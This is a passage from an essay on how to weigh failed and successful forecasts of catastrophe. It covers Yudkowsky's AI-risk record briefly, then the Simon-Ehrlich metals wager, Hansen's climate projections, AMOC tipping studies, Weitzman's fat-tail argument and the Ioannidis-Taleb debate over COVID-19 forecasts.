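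How much Yudkowsky's record should count against him depends on whether a reader relies on his judgment or his argument. Someone who believes the risk is high because Yudkowsky does should become less confident on learning that he was once confident about an extinction that did not happen. Someone who has followed his argument and finds it convincing has less reason to, because the claim that training produces unintended preferences does not depend on what he thought about nanotechnology at 20. His failure to anticipate language models is more damaging, since his expectations came from the same understanding of AI that supports the argument in the book. Yudkowsky accepts that predictions should be made in advance. In 2021 he told Christiano that it was not enough to call the language model GPT-3 unsurprising afterwards without having said so beforehand.

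## Environmental forecasts: the Simon-Ehrlich wager and the record of climate models

Two older warnings about the environment can be checked more fully because the dates they named have long passed. In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *The Population Bomb* that population growth had outrun the food supply. Twenty years later James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told the US Congress that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, and published calculations of how far the warming would go. Ehrlich's best-known predictions failed, while Hansen's came fairly close after adjusting for the gases that people actually emitted. Neither result settles whether the outcomes the two men feared most will happen.

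### The famine forecast

Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines that each killed more than 100,000 people killed fewer than 9 million in total between 1970 and 2022. In the century before 1970, when far fewer people were alive, they killed about 130 million. Even 200 million deaths, the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean, would have been more than twenty times the toll from 1970 to 2022.

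All such figures are rough, and these leave out deaths from long-term undernourishment outside famines. But Ehrlich had forecast famines for a particular decade.

The famine forecast tested Ehrlich's theory, because mass starvation was a stage in his argument and not a side prediction. Suppose his theory made famine on that scale 80% likely within twenty years, and his opponents' view made it 5% likely. The absence of such a famine then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers an undecided reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to 17%. Ehrlich had also ruled out a defence sometimes made for failed warnings, that they prompted the response that averted the danger. Plant breeders were spreading high-yielding wheat and rice at the time, but he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

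The failure counts against the claim that food would run out within a decade or two. Someone who expects a growing population to ruin soils and the climate over two centuries would not have predicted famine in 1975, so its absence is little evidence against that view. Famine deaths have recently risen again, and the last five years of the foundation's data include as many as all of 1990 to 2000. But the foundation blames famines on conflict, policy decisions and failing systems, which are not the causes Ehrlich described.

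### A bet on five metals

Ehrlich also wrote that, if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity overcomes shortages, offered to take that bet and then proposed a more practical one. Ehrlich could choose any raw material whose price governments did not control, and any date more than a year away. Simon would bet that the price, adjusted for inflation, would be lower by then.

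Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich's side the difference. If the metals cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay Simon. The terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect, because prices cannot fall below zero, so his side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

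Industry needs these metals for electronics, cars and buildings, so Ehrlich's theory implied that a growing population would start to exhaust the supply and push prices up (Northern Public Radio, 2014). The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, more than in any previous decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Even without that adjustment, tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07 with no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

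Ehrlich would have won the bet in most ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007, although Simon's admirers have treated the cheque as proof that resources do not run short. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, simulated buying the same basket in each year from 1900 and followed its real price up to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 59% of the 83 periods of 25 years. The decade in which he actually bet was among the 15 worst for him.

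Those percentages are less reliable than they look, because the 98 periods overlap and contain only about ten separate decades. The decade that began in 1900, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the one that began in 1901. Two earlier researchers whom Kiel and colleagues cite examined the ten separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, and the century as a whole.

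The result also depends on the end date. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. Yet Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* reports that by 2024 only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980, though its basket leaves out tungsten. In 1996 Simon bet a forestry professor that the real price of timber would fall over five years, but he paid up after one year.

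The choice of measure can also change the winner. HumanProgress, a website sympathetic to Simon's view, redid the calculation with a modified method for 110 ten-year periods up to 2019. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Luck or insight?* reports the result in labour time, the hours someone must work to buy the metals. By that measure, the basket became more abundant by an average of 1.75% a year. But labour time falls whenever wages rise faster than prices, even if the metals are running out, so it measures what people can afford better than it measures how much metal is left.

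Even a clear trend in metal prices would be only weak evidence about the collapse of civilization. Kiel and colleagues point out that recessions, wars, cartels and speculators all move prices. How much Simon's win should count depends on which theory it tests. Under a strict scarcity theory, in which population growth must raise metal prices within ten years, falling prices might have had a 20% chance. If they had a 60% chance under Simon's theory, the result has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers belief in strict scarcity from 50% to 25%. Under a theory in which people slowly wreck the atmosphere and the soil, falling prices might have had a 50% chance, so the same result lowers belief in that theory only from 50% to 45%.

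Ehrlich made a version of this point when he lost. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quoted his complaint that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and, passing the tenth floor, reports how well things are going. The comparison assumes that a collapse is under way, but an observer could time even a falling man between floors. Ehrlich needed a similar measure, one that had to worsen on the way to collapse. He later wrote that he had considered renewable resources a better indicator than metals but had gone along with the bet anyway.

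Ehrlich also made the more damaging admission that he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down. James Salzman, a professor of environmental law and a friend of Ehrlich's for thirty years, recalls this in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026). Price rises encourage people to find new deposits and substitutes, and Ehrlich's reasoning had left this out. That omission would have been a flaw in his theory even if he had bet on a different decade and won.

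### The rematch that Simon refused

Simon wanted to bet again for higher stakes. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider responded by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 predictions about the decade from 1994 to 2004. They predicted a warmer world with more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland and firewood per person, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reprints all 15 predictions in full.

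Simon declined all 15. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He preferred direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food supply and mortality.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, calculated that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call (as reported in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*). When they extended the comparison towards the present, the count changed to nine against three, partly because deaths from AIDS rose as predicted and then fell steeply. On the measures Simon had suggested, he would have won almost everything, and only skin cancer moved against him. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004.

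Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon. The economist Bryan Caplan, who writes *Bet On It*, adds that several of the 15 predictions would come true if human progress continued; for example, people stop burning firewood as they grow richer. Simon could expect to lose such bets even if he was right about the world. The same is true of the carbon dioxide prediction, since both sides would have been nearly certain its concentration would rise.

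Salzman thinks the episode favours Ehrlich. He argues that nobody buys or sells a stable climate, clean air or biodiversity, so no rising price prompts inventors to find substitutes, and that the metals bet left out the most important part of the environment. He is right about the omission, but a rise in carbon dioxide is not in itself a loss of welfare, and the two camps disagreed about whether it would cause one. A useful bet needed a measure of harm that Ehrlich expected to rise and Simon expected to fall. The prediction that the world would grow less rice and wheat per person came closest to providing one.

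### Hansen's three scenarios

Schneider's side of the second wager rested on a theory that could predict whether the world would warm and by how much. Its central quantity is radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases raise it. A climate model calculates the warming that would follow from an assumed path of forcing, so its output is a conditional forecast, which applies only if forcing follows that path.

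In 1988 Hansen and his colleagues ran their climate model on three emissions scenarios. In Scenario A, emissions grew so fast that they expected actual emissions to fall below it eventually. In Scenario C, drastic cuts kept forcing roughly constant after 2000. Scenario B lay between the two, and they thought it was perhaps the most plausible. Over the next three decades, the Scenario B projection overestimated warming by about 54%, and critics of climate science have often cited this error.

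In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared Hansen's three projections and 14 others, published between 1970 and 2001, with later observations. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Judged on warming alone, 10 of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

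Hausfather and colleagues then asked how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, so a model that warms by 0.6 degrees for each extra watt per square metre has an implied response of about 2.2 degrees. On this test 14 of the 17 projections passed, now including Scenario B. Its forcing had grown 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of gases that includes CFC refrigerants. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, which means the model was about 21% too sensitive, within the margin of error.

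The table gives skill scores for some of the projections. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with observations, and a score of 0 means the projection did no better than a forecast of no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming alone | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
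| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First UN climate panel report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The early successful forecasts were impressive because they were risky. In the 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades, so someone who doubted the greenhouse theory would have given steady warming a low probability. If the doubter gave it 20% and the theory implied 90%, the warming that followed has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the theory from 50% to 82%.

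### When a correction is fair

Changing a forecast's inputs after the event resembles the rescues that Popper objected to in Marxism, but it is allowed here because the model never predicted the inputs. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explains that a model with perfect physics would still have forecast wrongly if its makers had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. Hansen published his assumptions in advance, and anyone can replace them with estimates of actual forcing without changing the physics.

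The correction can also lower a model's score, which is the best evidence that it is more than an excuse. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched observed temperatures almost perfectly but did poorly after the correction. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the air warms immediately, ignoring the delay while the ocean absorbs heat, and this made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small. The two errors cancelled, so the forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Across all the projections, the average score is the same before and after the correction.

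The method is unreliable for Scenario C because it assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing. The ocean responds slowly, so a model keeps warming for years after its forcing levels off. Dividing that warming by a forcing that has barely changed makes the model look too sensitive. The method works when forcing grows fairly steadily, at close to the real rate.

Scientists find it hard to measure the forcing from aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight, so a less careful forecaster could pick whichever value made an old projection fit. Hausfather and colleagues reduced this risk by using a thousand estimates of past forcing and five temperature records. Co-author Gavin Schmidt works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, but the team published its code and data, so critics can repeat the calculation with other choices.

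Correcting a forecast for the very thing in dispute would be worse. Ehrlich claimed to know whether farmers could raise crop yields in time, so his famine forecast should not be excused for a wrong assumption about yields. Hansen's critics disputed how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of gas, and his forecast could still fail on that point after being corrected for actual emissions. The correction does excuse him from predicting emissions, which is a separate skill, as is predicting how quickly green technology spreads. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs all three kinds of prediction.

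### Bets on warming

Some climate scientists have bet money on the warming trend. In the earliest well-known wager, in 1989, Hansen bet the sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that global temperature would set a new record within three years. It did so in 1990, and Ellsaesser paid.

In 2005 the British climate modeller James Annan proposed a larger bet, offering $10,000 that the world would keep warming. Seven prominent sceptics turned him down, according to E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, but two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, accepted. The bet was on whether 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003, and DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reports that both sides agreed beforehand to use temperature data from a US government centre. Annan won clearly. Two years later, according to RealClimate,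 the Russians had neither paid nor answered his emails.

The odds people accept on a bet can be more informative than its result. Richard Lindzen, a physicist known for doubting the danger of warming, would bet on cooling only at odds so long that they implied he mostly expected warming. The economist Chris Hope found two sceptics who bet him £1,000 each, at even odds, that 2015 would not be hotter than 2008. He then bet on a cooler 2015 with Annan, who gave him odds of 4 to 1. Skeptical Science's *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* explains that Hope stood to gain about £1,333 whichever year was hotter. He could profit without an opinion of his own because the sceptics and Annan assigned different probabilities to a hotter 2015.

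Short bets can still give misleading results. A commenter on RealClimate's review of these wagers recalls that Annan lost £100 to David Whitehouse, who had bet that no year from 2008 to 2011 would beat the record set in 1998. No year did in the temperature series they had chosen, though the commenter says that another series would have reversed the result. Annan was right about the trend, but four years is too short for it to stand out reliably from natural variation.

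Betting on steady trends also worked against people who expected sudden disaster. William Connolley, another climate scientist, repeatedly won bets that Arctic sea ice would shrink at roughly its existing rate, against rivals who predicted that it would soon vanish. According to RealClimate, the winners of climate bets mostly relied on straightforward projections without "dramatic non-linearities". These wins don't show whether the same method would predict a dramatic change if one were coming.

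### From a trend to a threshold

Many climate scientists worry most about a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents in which warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Melting ice and extra rain add fresh water, which is lighter and sinks less readily, so the current weakens. It then carries less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Past some threshold, this feedback could shut the circulation down even if warming stopped. Northwestern Europe would become much colder, and the tropical rain belts would move.

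The models' record on average temperature supports one part of this argument, because it gives good reason to expect more warming, and with it more meltwater and rain. But it helps very little in locating the threshold. The AMOC mostly moves heat from one place to another, so two models can project similar global averages but different changes in the Atlantic. If a nearby threshold and a distant one would both have produced the warming seen since 1970, that warming is not evidence for one over the other.

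Scientists have other reasons to take a threshold seriously. Ice cores and ocean sediments indicate that the circulation changed abruptly several times during the last ice age. But large ice sheets bordered the North Atlantic at the time, and nobody has observed such a change in a climate like today's.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. A system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens found this pattern in sea-surface temperatures and extrapolated it to estimate the date. In a response, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues used the same method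 but allowed for gaps in the old measurements and for other reasonable choices of data. They got dates from 2050 to 8065.

Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Jonathan Baker and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped entirely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface and an equal amount had to sink somewhere. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continue to 2300 or 2500. The sinking that feeds the deep current in the North Atlantic shut down in every high-emission simulation and in some with moderate or low emissions.

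The findings conflict partly because the studies define a shutdown differently. Drijfhout and colleagues count a very weak, shallow remnant of the flow as a shutdown, while Baker and colleagues count a weakened flow as survival. The length of the simulations also matters, because a model that shows no collapse by 2100 may show one by 2200.

Drijfhout and colleagues also found an earlier stage that can be checked. In the simulations that end in a shutdown, deep mixing in the Labrador, Irminger and Nordic seas collapses first, around the middle of this century. Oceanographers measure this mixing, so the simulations would lose credibility if it stayed vigorous through the 2050s and gain some if it faded for good. But the mixing varies a lot from one winter to the next, and instruments have monitored the strength of the overturning continuously only since 2004. A clear answer may take decades,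 and it could come after the circulation has passed the point of recovery.

### Weitzman's argument about extremes

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that such gaps in knowledge should dominate climate policy. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. More data narrow the middle of the range of estimates, but extreme values are rare by definition, so data constrain them least. The probability of extreme warming therefore falls slowly as the warming gets larger, which makes the distribution fat-tailed. If losses grow faster than the probability shrinks, the worst cases outweigh all the others.

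Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the warming cuts its probability to one eighth but multiplies the loss by ten. Each doubling then adds 1.25 times as much to the expected loss as the one before (10/8), so the total grows without limit. Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the dismal theorem, for a standard way of valuing consumption in which each further loss hurts more as people approach having nothing.

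He did not conclude that society should spend an infinite amount on the climate. The loss must have some ceiling, such as the value people place on the survival of civilization. But the recommended spending then depends heavily on where an economist sets that ceiling, which temperature measurements cannot determine. On this view, forty more years of accurate temperature forecasts would improve the least important part of the estimate.

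William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the loss people feel must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the second condition means that society would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, such as from a large asteroid strike. But people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits.

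Nordhaus also ran his own model with pessimistic assumptions. It produced a catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive, high temperatures did very severe damage, and governments did nothing for a long time. He thought governments were unlikely to keep doing nothing, because people would see the first two conditions coming true and cut emissions. This is a good argument about warming that builds up measurably over decades, but a weaker one about a collapse of the AMOC, where the visible damage could begin after feedback has made the collapse impossible to stop by cutting emissions.

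## Pandemics: the Ioannidis-Taleb debate and forecasts that change what happens

Weitzman's argument that extreme cases should dominate policy came up again in 2020, over a disaster already under way. Governments had closed schools and businesses because of COVID-19, partly based on forecasts, many of which had turned out badly wrong. The forecasting researchers Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis arranged a debate about this in the *International Journal of Forecasting* between John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for criticising unreliable research, and Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the two published short statements on the same day and then wrote longer papers answering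 each other.

Both men thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis thought that governments needed forecasts and that better data could improve them. Taleb thought that the forecasters had tried to predict something unpredictable, and that their critics made the same mistake by grading those predictions.

### The failed forecasts

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) collected forecasts that had influenced American officials or newspapers and compared them with what happened. The table gives some of their main examples.

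| What forecasters predicted in spring 2020 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds needed in New York State | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients on 10 April |
| Intensive care beds needed in New York State | up to 40,000 | 4,908 in use on 10 April, and falling |
| Deaths in Georgia in the month after it reopened | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths per day on 1 June | about 3,000 | 731 |
| Total US deaths by the end of June if states reopened | 350,000 | about 122,700 |

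Forecasts were also inaccurate over very short periods. Ioannidis and his co-authors checked four models that predicted each state's deaths for the following day. In most states, fewer than one forecast in five came within 10% of the recorded number.

Later and larger studies support much of this criticism. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024) found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. While large waves were growing, the forecast ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. Deaths were somewhat easier to predict than cases, because they follow cases after a delay. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that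 several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead.

One reason for the errors is that epidemics grow exponentially. An outbreak that starts with one infection and doubles every three days reaches about a million infections in 60 days. If it doubles every four days, it reaches about 33,000. An error of one day in the doubling time therefore changes the 60-day forecast by a factor of 32. Many modellers also assumed that everyone was equally likely to meet and infect everyone else, which exaggerates how far a disease will spread.

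The examples are all of forecasts that were too pessimistic, but forecasters also made large errors in the other direction. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year. The experts did better than the public but still substantially underestimated it. Ioannidis said that same month that COVID-19 would probably kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season, and by the end of June the death count was three times that number. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, criticised Ioannidis's first statement for leaving out this forecast. In the longer paper, Ioannidis admits that he had not imagined nursing homes would still be unprotected.

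One of the supposedly failed forecasts later came true. In June the public health researcher Ashish Jha said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths in September. Ioannidis and his co-authors listed this forecast as doubtful because daily deaths had since fallen below the rate Jha assumed. Daily deaths then rose again, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September.

### A perfect record that misses almost everything

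Taleb (2020) replied that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had been right. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) develop this point in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, arguing that nobody should make or grade a single-number forecast of a quantity like pandemic deaths. Such quantities are fat-tailed, meaning that a few rare and enormous events account for most of the total.

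A simple example shows the problem. Each year, a disease kills 1,000 people with probability 0.99 and 10 million with probability 0.01. The expected number of deaths, which is the average over a very long run of years, is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,990

A forecaster who always predicts 1,000 deaths is exactly right in 99% of years and has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of a perfect 30-year record. Yet the forecast misses 99% of the expected deaths. A rival who always predicts 100,990 predicts the average correctly but is wrong every year, usually by a factor of about 100. Neither forecast would help a government decide how many hospital beds to keep in reserve.

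Thirty quiet years are also weak evidence about whether a bad year can happen. Someone who thinks the disease never kills more than 1,000 people would be certain of such a run, while someone who knows the true odds would give it a 74% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.74, or 1.35, which raises an undecided reader's confidence that a bad year can't happen only from 50% to 57%. Asking forecasters for probabilities instead of single numbers helps little before a bad year comes, because until then those who give it a 1% chance and those who give it 0% earn almost identical Brier scores.

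### When the average does not settle down

The example is easier than real life because it has only two outcomes and their probabilities are known. Cirillo and Taleb studied the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics and found that the largest ones roughly follow a power law:

P(deaths > x) = (L/x)^α

Here L is the size at which the pattern starts, and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly larger events become rarer. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that α is below 1 for pandemics.

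If α is 0.5, for instance, each doubling of the death toll multiplies the probability of exceeding it by only 0.71. Larger outbreaks therefore add more to the average than smaller ones, so the average grows without limit. The average also grows without limit for any other α of 1 or less. Taleb and his co-authors compare this to Weitzman's dismal theorem.

The true average cannot be infinite, because a disease cannot kill more people than exist. But that ceiling largely determines the average. With L at 1,000 deaths, α at 0.5 and a ceiling of 8 billion, the average outbreak kills about 2.8 million people. Half of all outbreaks kill fewer than 4,000, and only about one in fifty exceeds the average. Lowering the ceiling to 80 million cuts the average to about 280,000, although ordinary outbreaks look almost the same.

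Statisticians normally rely on the law of large numbers, which says that the average of a sample settles near the true average as the sample grows. For a normal distribution, such as people's heights, 30 observations give a useful estimate. Taleb and colleagues calculate that a power law with α around 1.13 would need about 100 trillion observations for an equally reliable estimate. At α of 1 or below, no sample is large enough. Forecasting records have a similar problem, because one future pandemic can outweigh all of a forecaster's errors so far.

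Taleb and his co-authors still think people can learn about such events by studying the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the extremes. Dutch engineers, for example, design dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any recorded, without predicting the year of the next flood.

### Lost outbreaks and the cost of precaution

Ioannidis and his co-authors replied that serious modellers already give a probability for every possible outcome rather than a single number for such quantities. This is true of many modellers, though the public often heard only one number. Gelman agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are "close to useless", but added that forecasting the whole distribution is very hard. He also warned against treating the top of a range as a prediction. A newspaper columnist had done this when accusing the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of repeatedly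 overestimating epidemics. The columnist compared actual deaths with the upper limits of Ferguson's ranges, which are supposed to be higher than the actual number in most cases.

They also objected to the list of 72 epidemics, because historians mostly record the worst ones. The first epidemic on the list from sub-Saharan Africa is HIV, dated to 1920. Thousands of earlier outbreaks may have killed more than 1,000 people each without leaving a record. Taleb and his co-authors replied that researchers who study extremes deliberately look at the largest events, and that their own estimate of α stayed below 1 on random subsets of the list.

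That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Random subsets show what happens when outbreaks are missing at random, but smaller outbreaks probably went unrecorded far more often than large ones. If 20 of 72 recorded epidemics had killed over a million people, a new one might seem to have a 28% chance of doing so. Adding 2,000 unrecorded smaller outbreaks would lower that chance to 1%, even though the 20 largest had not changed. This is a reference class problem. In the accepted version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues point out that nobody knows which set of past events a newly detected epidemic belongs to.

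They also argue that fat tails matter less for a particular disease once scientists have studied it. If a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, it cannot kill more than 80 million of the world's 8 billion people unless it becomes deadlier or medical care collapses. Taleb and his co-authors insist that the tail stays the same as knowledge improves. That is true of pandemics in general, because knowing how lethal one virus is doesn't reduce the number of people the next one could kill, but it is not true of a single well-studied virus.

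The two sides disagreed most about how much people should sacrifice for precaution. Taleb wrote that uncertainty makes the decision easier, because someone unsure of a pilot's skill should get off the plane. Ioannidis and his co-authors asked what the passenger should do if the plane is already in the air and the only alternative is a parachute that may have holes. They compared a long lockdown to asking the Dutch to emigrate because their land might flood. They also gave examples of precautions that did harm, the worst of which was New York's decision to move COVID-19 patients into nursing homes to free hospital beds for a surge that forecasters had exaggerated.

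Ioannidis's and Taleb's practical recommendations overlapped more than their rhetoric suggests. Both favoured masks and limits on large gatherings, which slow the spread and do little harm. Taleb and his co-authors described lockdowns as the result of failing to quarantine travellers early, and Ioannidis accepted a short lockdown while so little was known. Taleb's argument works well for early measures that do little harm, but it does not show how long a country should keep its schools closed, because the harm from closing them may also have extremes that nobody has measured.

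### Can better probabilities protect against extremes?

Taleb and his co-authors also called superforecasting a "masquerade", because they thought its supporters were using tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments had always been meant to help intelligence analysts judge short-term, moderately likely events, not to assess extreme risks. They think better probability estimates and protection against extremes complement each other, and they explain this with signal detection theory, which studies the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms.

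The table shows the trade-off for two groups, using rough figures based on tournament results. A false alarm rate of 16% means that 16% of harmless cases set off the alarm.

| Real threats detected | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters | False alarm rate, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

Better forecasters give fewer false alarms at every level of caution. Taleb is concerned with how cautious to be, which is for policymakers to decide and corresponds to choosing a row of the table. Better forecasting and caution are therefore compatible, but skill helps less as caution increases. Superforecasters halve the false alarms for someone content to detect half the threats, while someone who insists on detecting 99% would respond to nearly everything whichever group they consulted.

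Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they argue that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some claims of danger are frivolous, and to dismiss those claims, people have to judge how likely the danger is. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could stop genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

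Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the idea that the two approaches complement each other. They distinguish the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold from the expected loss above that threshold. For a threshold K, the expected loss from events above it is

K × P(X > K) + the sum of P(X > x) over all larger values of x

Multiplying the threshold by the probability of exceeding it gives only the first term, and the second can be far larger. For a power law with α above 1, the two terms sum to K × P(X > K) × α/(α − 1). The table uses a 1% chance that an epidemic kills more than a million people.

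| Tail exponent α | Probability of more than a million deaths | Expected deaths from such epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 1% | 110,000 |
| 1 or less | 1% | no limit except the size of the population |

Forecasters who correctly say 1% would earn the same score in every row, although the danger differs greatly between rows. The probability and the danger can even move in opposite directions. If epidemics above a million deaths became slightly rarer but ten times larger, a forecaster would be right to report a lower probability even though the danger had grown.

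Taleb and his co-authors also show how small errors in a probability become large errors in the estimated death toll. With α at 0.5 and L at 1,000, the toll with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 10 million, and the toll with a 0.5% chance is 40 million. Nobody's forecasting record is good enough to distinguish 1% from 0.5% reliably.

They go too far when they say that skill with probabilities provides no information about expected losses. In each row with a finite answer, doubling the probability doubles the expected deaths, so someone who knows the shape of the tail still gains from a better probability. Tetlock and his co-authors give a realistic example when they ask what an American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A precaution that cost 5% of the damage expected if a pandemic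 occurred would have been worth buying at 10% but not at 1%.

Taleb and his co-authors doubted that such refinements matter to anyone. They asked what a general would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. But officials make much larger errors than that, and correcting those could change a decision. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty countries and found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false alarms.

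Forecasters could get closer to what Taleb wants by giving separate probabilities for a million, ten million and a hundred million deaths. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that assessing extreme risks requires something like this. But events that reach the higher thresholds are so rare that nobody can collect enough outcomes to check who estimates their probabilities well.

Each side also demanded the other's track record. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to publish the results of his strategy for profiting from market crashes. Taleb and his co-authors called this unscientific, because one trading record cannot test a mathematical claim and a good record can hide a large risk. They noted that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in the 2008 crash. But they then asked why superforecasters were not rich if they were so good. Taleb's mathematical argument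 does not depend on his investment returns, nor do the superforecasters' tournament results depend on their wealth.

### The half-million deaths that assumed no response

A warning about an epidemic may also change how people behave, and so prevent the outcome it describes. The best-known example is *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, which simulated the Covid-19 epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. The researchers worked at Imperial College London and advised the British government. They placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, and assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

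The team calculated that if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus, which would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Newspapers around the world repeated these figures, often without the condition, which the team had described as unlikely. The team also estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting people over 70 would roughly halve the deaths. Stricter measures, which the government would tighten and relax over two years, would reduce British deaths to between 8,700 and 98,000, depending on the measures and how early they began.

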